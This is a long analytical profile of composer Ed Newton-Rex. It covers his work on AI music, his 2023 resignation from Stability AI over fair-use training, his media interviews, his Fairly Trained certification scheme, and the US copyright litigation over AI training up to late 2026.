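# Ed Newton-Rex's media interviews and broadcast appearances on AI and copyright

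## His career and what he said about AI music before he resigned

Ed Newton-Rex is a British composer and former technology executive who campaigns against training artificial intelligence on creative work without permission. Before that, he worked for more than a decade on software that generates music, and in early 2023 he was still telling the music industry that AI would be good for it. Since late 2023 he has made the case for requiring permission in broadcasts, newspapers, the music trade press and podcasts.

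### Career

Newton-Rex composes mostly for choirs. As a boy he sang in the choir of King's College, Cambridge, and he later studied music there. According to a biography from King's College London, his publishers are Boosey & Hawkes and Novello, and the groups he has composed for include the King's Singers.

In 2010 he began work on Jukedeck, one of the first companies to generate music with AI. Newton-Rex (2019) recalled in *Jukedeck* that he wondered why computers had not yet mastered music, given its mathematical basis, and that people he told about the project assumed he was joking. Investors would not fund a system that did not exist, so he learned to code and built the first version himself. This won him investment from Cambridge Enterprise, the University of Cambridge's investment arm. Patrick Stobbs, a childhood friend, joined him as co-founder, and in 2015 they launched a website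 for people who needed music for videos but could not compose it. The Next Web's *How ‘creative AI’ can change the future of music for everyone* (2017) listed the prices: nothing for individuals and small businesses, $21.99 for other users, and $199 to own a track's copyright.

Most accounts say that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, acquired Jukedeck in 2019. Reuters' *China's ByteDance ventures into AI-generated music with Jukedeck deal* (2019) describes a slightly narrower deal, in which ByteDance bought some of the start-up's intellectual property and hired several of its staff. Newton-Rex led ByteDance's AI music lab and then ran product for TikTok in Europe. He left in 2021 to become chief product officer of Voisey, a music-making app already owned by Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Cooke (2020) reported Snap's purchase in *Snapchat buys Voisey* in November 2020.

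Newton-Rex joined Stability AI in 2022 as vice-president of audio. The London company was best known for Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. His team built Stable Audio, a music generator trained on licensed recordings. He resigned in November 2023 because he disagreed with the company's view that training on copyrighted work is "fair use", as he explained in a public letter (Newton-Rex, 2023).

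### Generative AI, training data, licences and fair use

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video after learning patterns from large numbers of existing works, called its training data. Limelight's *Jukedeck uses artificial intelligence to create royalty free music* reprinted the explanation Newton-Rex gave the BBC while he ran Jukedeck: "You feed in loads of music", and the system learns how likely one note is to follow another. It can then use those probabilities to write a new sequence. Jukedeck's AI handled only the notes and chords, and separate software turned them into sound. Newer systems generate the sound directly, as he told Smith (2023) in *Stability AI’s outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken*.

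A licence is permission from a copyright holder to use a work, usually in return for payment or a share of revenue. Whether an AI developer in the United States needs one for training data depends largely on fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The statute, which the US government publishes on govinfo, gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of purposes that may qualify. It directs courts to consider four factors:

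- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the copier used, and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

A court weighs the fair use factors together rather than simply counting how many favour each side, according to *Copyright*, a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The fourth is the market-effect factor. A developer whose copying is fair use does not need permission or owe payment.

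### The Music Business Worldwide podcast, early 2023

About eight months before he resigned, Newton-Rex set out his views at length on a podcast with Tim Ingham, founder of the trade news site Music Business Worldwide. The episode appeared between late January and mid-March 2023. The previous episode, Music Business Worldwide's *As ChatGPT sets the internet aflame, will AI write the lyrics* (2023), came out on 23 January, and Lopez's *Ed Newton-Rex Joins MBW's Podcast To Talk AI, TikTok* announced the interview on Stability AI's site on 15 March. The year must be 2023 because Newton-Rex spent only one March at the company. His words below come from the abridged text that Music Business Worldwide published as *He built TikTok’s music AI tech* (2023).

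Ingham first asked Newton-Rex, who had worked on generative AI since 2010, whether he welcomed the sudden interest in it. Newton-Rex said he did, and that he had always believed the technology "will be a force for good". The first benefit he named was access to music-making. "Democratizing creativity" had long appealed to him, and he had seen it happen on a small scale at Jukedeck, where people generated a backing track, wrote a melody for it and recorded themselves singing. He thought the industry might find great singers this way who would never otherwise have had a producer.

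He was also drawn to the idea of music composed for a single listener. About four years into Jukedeck, when the work was going slowly and nobody else was talking about generative music, he watched the film *Her* on a plane. In one scene, an AI writes a piano piece (actually composed by the band Arcade Fire) for the man who has fallen in love with it. The scene renewed Newton-Rex's enthusiasm by showing him what personalised music could be.

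Newton-Rex said the main benefit of AI for the music industry was "increasing value for rights holders", though he conceded that this might sound counterintuitive. He reasoned that a finished recording is fixed, so it suits only some uses. With AI, its owner could lengthen it to fit a television advert, change the instruments to match the mood of a video, or recast it in another style, so that one track could serve many buyers. Ingham asked about "functional music", a phrase Universal Music's chief executive had used for tracks to run, relax or fall asleep to. Newton-Rex replied that a runner might want music that "reacts to your run", and that the companies that owned the songs people already loved were "in a perfect position" to supply it.

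This works as long as the owner of a song decides who may adapt it. If a developer instead trains a model on a whole catalogue without asking, and the model produces new tracks that compete with it, the catalogue's owner gains nothing and may well lose. Newton-Rex did not discuss this possibility in the printed interview. He spoke throughout as if rights holders would apply AI to their own music.

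Newton-Rex was most confident about popular music. He said the human-made hits that do well on social platforms "just will not be affected", because people care about "a connection to the artist", which he called "at least half of the reason that we love music". He expected a robot pop star at some point, since everything that can happen will happen, but only as a one-off. When Ingham asked whether streaming services and TikTok might come to rely less on licensed music as AI tracks improved, Newton-Rex could not see that happening. He argued that social media is about the culture of the day, and that a platform that gave up the songs everyone knew would take away part of what its users use to tell their stories.

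He had some evidence that sound alone would not protect musicians. In 2016 and 2017 he played audiences a Jukedeck track and a human one and asked which was which, and they split about evenly. He admitted to Ingham that he had "gamed" the exercise by choosing a particularly good AI track, and added that a proper Turing test would let the listener ask for changes. Even so, if audiences cannot reliably hear the difference, it matters more that, as he thought, human musicians could depend on listeners' interest in them as people.

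That argument is a reasonable defence of stars, but a much weaker one of people who write background music for adverts, whose names the audience never learns. Ingham pressed the point, observing that companies with billion-dollar valuations sold exactly this kind of music to video makers, and that Jukedeck's successors had a huge opportunity there. Newton-Rex knew the market well. YouTubers had been among Jukedeck's biggest users, and the site had produced around one and a half million tracks. He said a newer approach to the technology was now getting "crazy good results", but he declined to forecast what would happen to that business, calling prediction "a fool's game", and returned to popular music, which he felt sure about.

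He also vouched for his colleagues' motives. "I've never met anyone who works in this field who wants" AI music to threaten the industry, he said, adding that nearly all of them were musicians with musician friends. He had recently composed a piece to words written by ChatGPT, a choice he later had second thoughts about. When he asked himself whether this meant he would stop working with human lyricists, his answer was "Absolutely not." His remarks covered what people in the field intended, but not what their products would do once on sale or what companies run by non-musicians might want from those products.

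Newton-Rex told Ingham in the interview that the first sign of worry about AI music he met in his career came from a friend's mother. He sat beside her at a dinner party in the early 2010s, when he was still secretive about Jukedeck, and told her what he was building. She listened politely, then said, "I hope you fail in this endeavor." She wanted to believe that "there's something in music that is innately human". He said he had since heard the same view from some people in the industry, while others there saw the opportunity instead.

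He had been telling the story for years. Inverse's *Personal A.I. Composer Jukedeck Tests If Music Still Needs Humans* reported a version from a 2017 conference in London. In that version, she granted that much of music was mathematical but hoped that the top five per cent was emotion and memory, which machines could not replicate. He called this "a very good point" there. She does not mention copyright or musicians' pay in either version. She objected to the whole idea of a composing machine, and would presumably have disliked one trained on licensed music just as much.

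Near the end of the interview, Newton-Rex described a newspaper story about a person who had beaten an AI system at Go, seven years after a machine amazed everyone by beating a human. To him, this showed that such systems were "really useful party tricks" with gaps that a determined opponent could find. He was glad of those limits. The article's headline credits him with saying that robots will never replace human songwriters, but his printed answers don't include that statement. The closest is his remark that AI systems "shouldn't be replacing us", which is a view about how people ought to use them.

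### How far back the optimism went

In a 2017 written interview for the conference organiser RE•WORK, *Can a computer compose good music*, Newton-Rex said Jukedeck's purpose was "to democratise and personalise music creation" and predicted that musicians would use AI as a collaborator and a source of ideas. He told The Next Web the same year that composing was "the reserve of the elites" because it took a long and expensive education, and he compared the fear of AI music to the earlier uproar over electronic instruments.

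He was franker about jobs. "I think it would be misleading to say that AI won't take any jobs," he told The Next Web, and he expected some losses in every industry. The article also quoted a stock-music composer who thought others in his line of work would probably have to find another income once the software improved. Two years later, in an article about his company, Newton-Rex wrote that his team was thinking hard about how to keep AI music a tool for creativity, "as opposed to one that replaces the work that creative people do". He expected this to be one of the biggest questions about AI over the next few years. The printed podcast interview has no comparable admission, although the technology was far more capable by 2023. He may have been more careful in front of the music business or have grown more hopeful, but the text doesn't show which.

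In the printed interview, Ingham did not ask whether a developer needs a musician's permission before training on a song, and Newton-Rex did not bring it up. When he said that "people are just always going to want licensed music", he meant the hits on Spotify and Apple Music, which those services license to play. Music Business Worldwide shortened the conversation for print, so the subject of consent may have come up in the recording.

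In the 2017 interviews, he also treated training data as a limit on how good AI music could be, not as a question of permission. He told RE•WORK that AI had "only a fraction of the training data that humans have access to", meaning that a composer also draws on relationships, emotions and memories. Jukedeck's own method may have made permission a less obvious issue. According to Mother Jones' *Artificial Intelligence Transform The Way We Make Music* (2019), he trained its neural networks on thousands of melodies that his own team had composed in pop, blues, folk and other genres.

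## The resignation interviews of November 2023

Newton-Rex announced his resignation from Stability AI on X on 15 November 2023, and Music Business Worldwide published the same text as an article. His only subject was now training without permission, which he had not mentioned in the printed podcast interview.

A US Copyright Office consultation on generative AI and copyright had brought the disagreement to a head. Earlier that month, the office had published the thousands of comments it received, according to Complete Music Update's *Stability AI's VP Of Audio resigns* (2023). On the first page of its 23-page submission, Stability AI called AI development an "acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content" and said that fair use protected it. In US copyright law, a use is transformative if it gives the copied material a new purpose or character, which helps the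 copier under the first fair use factor. Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft also sent comments. In *Why one AI executive quit his job to protest creators' rights*, which introduced an interview with Newton-Rex in the technology newsletter Platformer, Schiffer wrote that the companies' central argument was that they had a right to train on copyrighted work without paying for it.

Newton-Rex's protest letter, *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, is friendly in tone. He thanked his colleagues and Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, for the chance to build Stable Audio. He thought the company took a more nuanced view than some of its competitors, and called its position on fair use "fairly standard" among large AI developers. But he had been unable to change the prevailing opinion there. He hoped people in other AI companies who shared his doubts would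 speak up, inside their companies or in public.

### The legal and moral arguments

His legal argument was based on the fair use factor that considers market effect. He argued that today's generative models "can clearly be used to create works that compete" with the works they were trained on, so he did not see how training "models of this nature" could be fair use.

Newton-Rex quoted the word "transformative" from Stability AI's submission but did not address it, though he called market effect only "one of the factors". He also counted the effects of a model's output as effects of the copying done to train it. The copying that needs a legal excuse happens during training, while the competing songs or pictures appear later, when somebody uses the finished model. Lawyers on the two sides now disagree most sharply about whether a court may attribute the effects of those later works to the original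 copying.

Newton-Rex set fair use aside when making his moral argument, since Congress had not designed it with generative AI in mind. He said that companies worth billions of dollars were training models on creators' work without permission, and that people could use those models to make content that competed with that work. He could not see how this was acceptable in a society that had "set up the economics of the creative arts such that creators rely on copyright".

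Newton-Rex argued that people had relied on a set of rules in building their working lives, and that AI companies were taking away the benefit of those rules. He did not claim that an artist has a natural right to control everything anyone learns from a painting. In his BBC interview, he said that many people create "often for literally no money", hoping that the copyright will be worth something one day.

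Newton-Rex's argument is better understood as a claim about what the law ought to protect, so a defeat in court would not refute it. A defender of fair use can fairly object that the copyright creators relied on always included exceptions, and that if training falls within one, nobody has broken a promise to them. But a composer who accepted 20 years ago that critics could quote her music and comedians could parody it had no reason to expect a machine that could use it to produce competing music in large quantities.

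### What he told the BBC, Sifted and TNW

In interviews over the next nine days, he kept to the same position but emphasized different parts of it. To a general audience he talked mainly about consent. In the BBC's *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*, he said it was "exploitative" for any AI developer to use creative work without consent, and stressed that he meant every company that shared Stability AI's view, which was most of them. He had already written twice in the letter of exploiting creators. None of his published quotations from these days includes "theft", a word he started using later.

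Speaking as a composer, he also told the BBC that he "wouldn't jump" at the chance to give AI developers his music for free, adding, "I don't think I'd consent." He remained optimistic about AI and planned to stay in the industry. He hoped people everywhere would come to accept that a developer must get permission to use a work from "the people who wrote it".

The rule he gave the BBC is broader than the one in his letter, where he objected to training models "which may replace" creators. A program trained on recordings only to help listeners find songs would replace no composer, so the letter gives little reason to object to it, but its developer would still need permission under the broader rule. That rule also doesn't account for a common arrangement in the music business, where the people who wrote a piece sign their rights over to a publisher or library that can then license it without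 asking them each time.

He discussed the law and the forms that deals could take with Smith of Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. He told Smith that AI models were "already to some degree replacing the demand for the original work", and added, "To me that says, 'This isn't fair use'." This is more confident than the letter, and he offered no sales figures to support it. Smith presented the market-effect factor as overriding Mostaque's claim that image generators' outputs were transformative, but the letter does not go that far.

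Newton-Rex was flexible about how developers compensated rights holders, whether by sharing revenue, paying for data upfront or giving them equity in the company. He wanted future legislation to set only one minimum standard, the creator's consent to training, because "not everyone wants the same thing". He later made consent the test for certification at Fairly Trained, the non-profit he launched in 2024. He told Smith he did not think the companies were "being evil". He thought they believed they were building powerful tools that would help people, and weighed the legal considerations with that in mind.

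He was uneasy about the business language he used with this audience. He told Smith that he "kind of" hated thinking of music as training data because it "dehumanises people's creative output". But he said an AI company had to see music as a resource, like the graphics chips it buys, and make whatever deals it needed to get it. The comparison was a shrewd one to make to founders, who already expect to pay for chips.

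He was a little more suspicious in TNW's *He quit a GenAI leader in protest* (2023), an interview published on the same day, 24 November. He said it was in the AI industry's interest "to make people think that only the big players" could license their data. The two remarks are compatible, since a company can sincerely believe in its product and still find it convenient to exaggerate how hard it is to pay for its materials.

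### Stable Audio as his example of licensing

Newton-Rex could answer claims that licensing was impractical by pointing to his own product, Stable Audio. Stability AI trained it on more than 800,000 files from AudioSparx, a stock music library that received a share of the revenue in return. The company launched it in September 2023, and a month later Time named it one of the year's best inventions. He told TNW that it had been the state of the art in music generation "for a couple of months". Before Stable Audio, developers had doubted that licensed collections were big or good enough to train a leading model.

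The same company had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on billions of pictures scraped from the web. The photo agency Getty Images was suing the company, alleging that it had taken 12 million of Getty's pictures.

Stable Audio is good evidence that a developer can license enough music to build a competitive product, but weaker evidence about other kinds of AI. Stability AI could negotiate with a single company because AudioSparx had already gathered a large catalogue, whereas no comparable library holds the rights to the text of the web. The other examples in the TNW article are similar to Stable Audio. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator partly on its own stock collection, and Nvidia licensed pictures from Getty Images, Shutterstock and Adobe. Even Bria AI, a start-up that TNW cited as proof that licensing could work on a small budget, got its data from stock agencies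 and artists.

Newton-Rex conceded to the BBC that the Stable Audio arrangement would not work for everybody, saying "I don't think there's a silver bullet." He told TNW that developers might need to "get a little inventive" and spend time on negotiations. He did not say in any of these interviews how much AudioSparx's musicians had earned, so it is also unclear whether a revenue share can make up for the work a composer loses to the model.

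### Stability AI's reply and the case for fair use

According to the BBC, Mostaque replied on X that fair use "supports creative development" and linked to the company's submission. Stability AI thanked Newton-Rex for his contribution and wished him well. Neither reply addressed the effect on creators' markets.

Others on X raised a harder objection. One, quoted by MusicRadar, asked why training a model was any different from a student reading a textbook or a musician being "influenced" by the Beatles. Two legal briefs from 2026 develop this objection in detail and together make the strongest current case against Newton-Rex's legal argument.

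The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) in August, in a lawsuit over AI models from the company Mosaic. EFF wrote it with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition whose partners include many developers of generative AI. Their central claim is that copyright exists to stop infringement and should encourage competition. Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of works, including one of Julia Quinn's Bridgerton novels, and somebody uses it to write romances that readers buy instead of hers. Quinn may lose sales, but EFF argues that nobody owns the romance genre, so she has no claim unless the new books are substantially similar to the parts of her novel that copyright protects.

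The US Department of Justice took a similar position on 1 September, when it intervened in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that a court must judge each use of a work separately. The purpose of training is to give a model statistical patterns in language, which is very different from informing or entertaining readers. A training copy also "does not reveal anything to the public at all", so it cannot stand in for the original. A publisher can sue if a model later reproduces its newspaper article, but it loses nothing that copyright protects if the model writes a different article on the same subject.

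Both briefs compare AI with writers who learn by imitation. The Department of Justice cites Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked and later published books that competed with his. EFF cites Naomi Novik, who learned her craft by writing fan fiction and went on to sell fantasy novels. The comparison shows that competition from someone who has studied your work cannot be unlawful in itself. It is less persuasive about scale, because a company can sell a trained model to millions of people at once, while Didion took years to become one more writer. The market-effect factor covers the size of the harm as well as its kind.

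The briefs also challenge Newton-Rex's confidence in licensing. EFF points to Common Crawl, a web archive of more than 9.5 petabytes that many developers train on. A developer would have to find and negotiate with the owners of pages that other people collected over a decade ago, and leave out works whose owners nobody can trace. EFF and the Department of Justice both warn that only the largest technology companies could afford the deals, but the department takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible.

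Some independent supporters of fair use agree with the government's analysis. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag broadly endorses it. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* does too, though its headline adds that the department has no credibility. The Copyright Office has been closer to Newton-Rex's position. According to the Department of Justice, the head of the office appeared to endorse a broad theory of market harm in a May 2025 report. The department told the court that her view deserved no deference.

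### The US courts in late 2026

No ruling has settled whether training generative AI is fair use. Two federal trial judges in California sided with developers on training in 2025, though each left them open to liability on other issues. In a case that book authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found the use of books for training highly transformative. But he did not excuse the company's downloads from pirate libraries, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI*.

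In the other case, against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of the comedian Sarah Silverman's claims a few days after Newton-Rex resigned. Schiffer quoted him calling one of the plaintiffs' theories "nonsensical". In 2025 Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, but wrote that AI could "flood the market with competing works" and that developers would therefore generally need to pay for the material they train on. Under this theory, which lawyers call market dilution, competition from new, dissimilar works counts as a harm when judging fair use. It is very close to what Newton-Rex had written in 2023.

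The argument did not help the plaintiffs, who had barely made it. Chhabria's remarks do not bind other courts, and the Department of Justice calls his reasoning "deeply flawed" because he treated training and output as one continuous use. A judge now supports Newton-Rex's premise, but Newton-Rex's conclusion was too strong. He could not see how such training could be fair use, and two judges have since found that it was, on the facts before them. A rights holder who makes Newton-Rex's argument in court will need evidence of lost sales or falling prices, which he did not offer in 2023.

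The Third Circuit issued the first appeals court decision on AI training on 29 September 2026. It held that Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had not made fair use of the headnotes (short summaries of points of law) in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had used the material for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly.

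The Ross decision gives Newton-Rex's position limited support. Jahner (2026) pointed out before the hearing, in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that Ross's system was not generative. It also competed more directly with the company it had copied than a chatbot competes with most authors. The court itself stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Supporters of fair use dispute even the narrower result, including Authors Alliance in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

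The OpenAI litigation in New York may produce a more direct answer. Bledsoe (2026) reported in *WTF now?! #59* that outside groups had filed more than 50 briefs in the case by early November. In one brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that a market in licences for AI training already exists and that harm to it should count. Newton-Rex used the AudioSparx deal to show that licensing was possible. The deal also supports the Alliance's claim, since a developer that trains without a licence avoids a fee that another developer has paid. However, the argument can become circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitled the owner to charge one.

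Newton-Rex's market-effect argument is probably strongest for music. People use chatbots for tasks like editing emails and translating documents, most of which don't compete with novelists. A music generator makes only music, which people can use in the same videos and playlists as the recordings it was trained on. Music Business Worldwide reports that Universal and Sony are making this argument against the AI music companies Suno and Udio. The government's brief deals only with text, but if a judge applied its distinction between training and output to songs, the record companies could no longer use a flood of AI tracks to show that the training was unlawful.

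## Explaining licensing to general audiences in 2024

On 17 January 2024, two months after he resigned, Newton-Rex launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies generative AI models whose developers did not use unlicensed copyrighted work. He spent much of that year explaining licensing to people outside the music and technology businesses, in magazine interviews, a TED talk and an open letter.

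### How Fairly Trained works

In an early 2024 interview with Scientific American, *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex said, "I left Stability without a plan." His resignation had attracted more attention than he expected, and he kept telling journalists that some companies trained only on licensed work. When they asked where those companies were, he thought a certificate would be the quickest way to identify them.

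A company applies in writing. It describes its training data and the internal processes that stop employees from using anything else. Under the rules in Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all the data must fall into one of four categories:

- works that somebody with the necessary rights has supplied for training under a contract;
- works under an open licence that suits the use;
- works in the public domain everywhere in the world;
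- works that the developer owns outright.

The same conditions apply to any outside model the developer builds on. Fees depend on revenue, from $650 in the first year for the smallest companies to $6,500 for those with revenue above $10 million. Fairly Trained reviews each certificate annually.

A developer that relies on fair use cannot qualify for certification. But a licence from a record label or a stock image library counts as consent, which is a weaker requirement than the one Newton-Rex had called for in his BBC interview, permission from creators themselves. If a label owns a singer's recordings, a certified model could be trained on them without anyone asking her. This may be the only workable rule, since labels and libraries hold the rights. At its launch, Fairly Trained left other difficult questions for future certificates, including whether developers should have to ask first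 or could train on any work until its owner objected (an "opt-out"). By January 2026, Fairly Trained had not announced any such certificate on its blog.

"A lot of this is trust-based right now," Newton-Rex told Scientific American. He told TIME he thought trust would be enough at first, because a company that gave false information could lose its certificate and most companies that relied on fair use were "pretty forthright" about it. Abeba Birhane, who studies the contents of large AI datasets, told TIME that checking those contents required seeing the datasets themselves. Her objection holds even if every applicant is honest, because a developer can be wrong about what its supplier had the right to sell.

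In *A Q&A with AI regulator Ed Newton-Rex*, an email interview for the music technology site Music Hackspace, Aversano asked Newton-Rex how he knew what data each company used. "They share their data with us confidentially," he replied. TIME had reported that Fairly Trained did not ask for datasets to audit, so he may have meant that companies shared descriptions of their data.

His point about forthright companies is weaker now. In *Guilt-free AI?*, McEvoy (2026) found that AI music companies heavily emphasized ethics and transparency in their press releases, including Suno, which had admitted training its early models on music scraped from the internet without permission. When every company claims to be responsible, an outside certificate is more useful to customers, but they also have more reason to want the certifier to examine the data.

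Newton-Rex told Aversano that people could trust Fairly Trained because it had no financial backing from either side of the debate. It did have allies on one side, as Universal Music Group and the Association of American Publishers endorsed the launch. The association's head, Maria Pallante, joined the advisory committee, whose other members included the composer Max Richter and Tom Gruber, one of the creators of Apple's assistant Siri. Newton-Rex hoped that legislation would eventually make the certificate unnecessary and let him close the organisation.

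### Small companies and language models

Ben Guarino, who interviewed him for Scientific American, pointed out that all nine models certified so far came from relatively small companies. Newton-Rex said he had approached small companies because they had less red tape, but he conceded that many of the largest developers couldn't have met the standard anyway.

Guarino also noted that none of the nine generated text. Newton-Rex knew of no large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that could qualify. He blamed a race to build the biggest models and attract the most funding, and added that people in the industry "feel they can get away with it".

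On 20 March 2024, Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* named five more companies, including 273 Ventures, whose KL3M was the first certified language model. According to VentureBeat, which credits Wired with breaking the news, the developers had collected public-domain material such as US government documents and old legal filings. They built KL3M for tasks like drafting contract clauses and invoices. In their own tests, it predicted legal text and wiki entries more accurately than ten other models, including GPT-2 Large.

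In August, Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* addressed products that combine several models. An image generator, for example, may use three, each trained on different data and some made by other companies. A developer can certify one of them but must now tell users which parts of the product the certificate does not cover. The music generator Jen and the voice tool Kits AI were the first to receive the new badge.

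Newton-Rex put the total at 18 companies that October. An undated list on Fairly Trained's website names 13 holders of the original certificate, 11 of which make music or soundscapes. Bria, the only image company among the first nine, is no longer listed. The certificate still had some commercial value in July 2025, when Voicemod (2025) advertised it in a press release for a custom voice tool. But none of the companies in Fairly Trained's announcements is one of the large developers whose behaviour Newton-Rex most wanted to change.

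### The AI he still wanted, and a choral piece

Newton-Rex told Scientific American that he was still "a proponent of generative AI". He called it "a waste of time" to use the image generator Midjourney to redo paintings in the style of a video game, but he was excited by AI that helped people make things themselves. He imagined cheap personal tutors, especially for music, since funding for music education had been declining in the UK.

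A year earlier, on the Music Business Worldwide podcast, he had cited people singing over Jukedeck's backing tracks as an example of democratizing creativity. Now he wanted AI to teach people to write the music. Most of the companies he had certified were closer to the Jukedeck model. Boomy, for example, lets people create and sell songs, and its entry on the Fairly Trained list puts the total at more than 18 million songs. The certificate covers where a developer gets its data, regardless of how people use the product.

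In 2022, Newton-Rex set AI-generated words to music in *I stand in the library*, a piece for choir and piano that the vocal group Voces8 performed in a concert broadcast in August 2023. Guarino asked whether he would do this again. "I think I wouldn't, to be honest," Newton-Rex said. He said everything had been very experimental at the time, and that he would now probably use AI only as a "creative spark".

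Newton-Rex's *I stand in the library (SATB with divisi & piano)* is almost certainly the piece he had mentioned on the podcast. The printed podcast interview attributes the words to ChatGPT, but he told This Week Culture that he had generated them with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, before writing the music. In his programme note for the published score, he called AI "a valuable source of inspiration".

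His change of mind was smaller than it appears. Three months before he resigned, he told The Next Web (2023) that the piece was an artistic experiment and that he was "going back to normal poetry". He gave no ethical reason then, and didn't clearly give one to Scientific American either. Still, he could hardly have repeated the experiment with a leading language model in 2024, since by his own account none could have earned his certificate.

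### Engineers, chips and data

In the Scientific American interview, Newton-Rex made the argument he would repeat most often that year. He said building a generative AI system takes three resources: talented people, chips and training data. Companies were spending millions of dollars on the people and chips, and he could not see how they could justify "trying to get for free the other key resource".

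This argument extended the comparison with graphics chips that he had drawn when speaking to Sifted, though he no longer showed any unease about it. People could follow the argument without knowing copyright law, so it suited a general audience.

In *How AI Models Steal Creative Work*, a talk at TEDAI San Francisco on 22 October 2024, Newton-Rex said companies sometimes spent a million dollars per engineer and up to a billion per model. He gave the Guardian the same figures that week, in remarks that The Art Newspaper (2024) reprinted. Publishers Weekly reported that he used them again in Washington in 2025. The TED Tech podcast later released the talk under the same title.

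The spending shows that large developers could afford to pay something for data, but not that they owe it. AI companies also use free software and published research without paying, and the question in the fair use cases is whether they may train on copyrighted work for free too. Copying a song also doesn't use it up, whereas a chip can do only one company's work at a time. Newton-Rex made a better comparison in the same talk, to streaming services and merchandise makers, which pay for creative work even though their copies leave the original intact.

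His language had become harsher too. In his opening sentence he called the technology amazing but objected to "stealing the work of the world's creators" to build it. In his November 2023 interviews he had called the practice exploitative.

Much of the talk presented evidence that AI already competed with the people whose work it was trained on. The artist Kelly McKernan lost 33 per cent of their income "almost overnight" after people began using an image generator to imitate their style. The freelance marketplace Upwork found that generative AI had cut demand for writing jobs by 8 per cent, and by 18 per cent for low-value ones. (Publishers Weekly, reporting on the Washington version of the talk, applied the 18 per cent figure to more complex writing, which reverses the meaning.) An AI song had reached number 48 in the German chart.

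These examples are better than anything he offered in 2023, but they don't isolate the effect of unlicensed training. McKernan is one artist, and was suing three AI companies, including Stability AI, over the use of McKernan's work. The Upwork figures measure what happened when clients could get text from a chatbot. Freelancers would presumably have lost just as many jobs to a chatbot trained entirely on licensed text.

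### Whether AI learns as people do

Newton-Rex gave Aversano two reasons for rejecting the comparison between AI training and a student's learning. The first was that a model trained on all the world's production music (the stock music that film and television makers license) could replace demand for nearly all of it, which no human could do. The second was that artists work within "an implicit social contract." He said they have always known that other people would learn from their work, but did not expect billion-dollar companies to build competing products from it.

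In the TED talk he added that students or their families pay for many of the books and lessons they learn from, while AI companies make multiple copies without paying. To show the scale, he gave estimates of two and a half million AI images a day and ten AI songs a second, and he called it "preposterous" to treat human and AI learning alike.

The point about payment is weak. A student who buys a novel pays for the book, not for a licence to learn from it, and Newton-Rex would surely still object if a developer bought one copy of everything. His argument from the social contract is more persuasive, but mainly for older work. Anybody who publishes a story today knows that a developer may train on it, yet unlicensed training doesn't become fair just because people expect it. Newton-Rex therefore needs a reason why the old understanding was better, and his best one is scale.

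In their 2026 briefs, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the US Department of Justice reject that reason as a matter of copyright law, because they do not count competition from dissimilar work as a harm. But Newton-Rex has a good answer to the question of what the law should be, since legislators often allow individuals to do things that they restrict on an industrial scale.

Scale is also a problem for his own solution, because a fully licensed model could replace demand for production music just as thoroughly as an unlicensed one. Composers in the licensed catalogue might receive a share of the revenue, while those outside it would face the same competitor and get nothing. Licensing addresses the complaint that companies use people's work without paying, but it does much less to protect musicians' livelihoods in general.

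### Whether developers can license enough

OpenAI told the House of Lords that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models" without copyrighted materials, according to VentureBeat. In the TED talk, Newton-Rex replied that developers had plenty of other sources. AI companies and rights holders had made 27 major deals in the previous year. Developers could add public-domain text, such as the 500 billion words in the Common Corpus dataset, and synthetic data, meaning material generated by another AI model.

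Synthetic data is less useful as an alternative to licensing than he suggested, because Fairly Trained requires the model that generates the data to meet the same conditions as the model trained on it. This rules out text from chatbots trained on scraped work.

He also rejected the warning that only the largest companies could afford licences. In his experience, the companies that licensed everything were start-ups, which often shared revenue instead of paying large fees upfront. This is a good answer for music, where most of his examples came from, but it doesn't address the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection about the web, because a developer must find a page's owner before offering a share of revenue.

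Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* presented KL3M as evidence against the claim that developers needed copyrighted text. But OpenAI had made that claim about leading models, and KL3M was a small model for legal work. Researchers at 14 institutions later ran a larger test, using eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including 130,000 books from the Library of Congress. Engadget's *It turns out you can train AI models without copyrighted material* reported that the work was very laborious and that the resulting model roughly matched Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023.

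Both projects disprove the broadest version of the claim, that nobody can build a useful language model without unlicensed work, but they don't support Newton-Rex's promise to the TED audience that developers who license their data will end up with models "just as capable, just as powerful". Their developers didn't need to pay authors because they chose text that was free to use, so the projects provide little evidence of what would happen if a developer tried to buy licences for a whole library of modern books.

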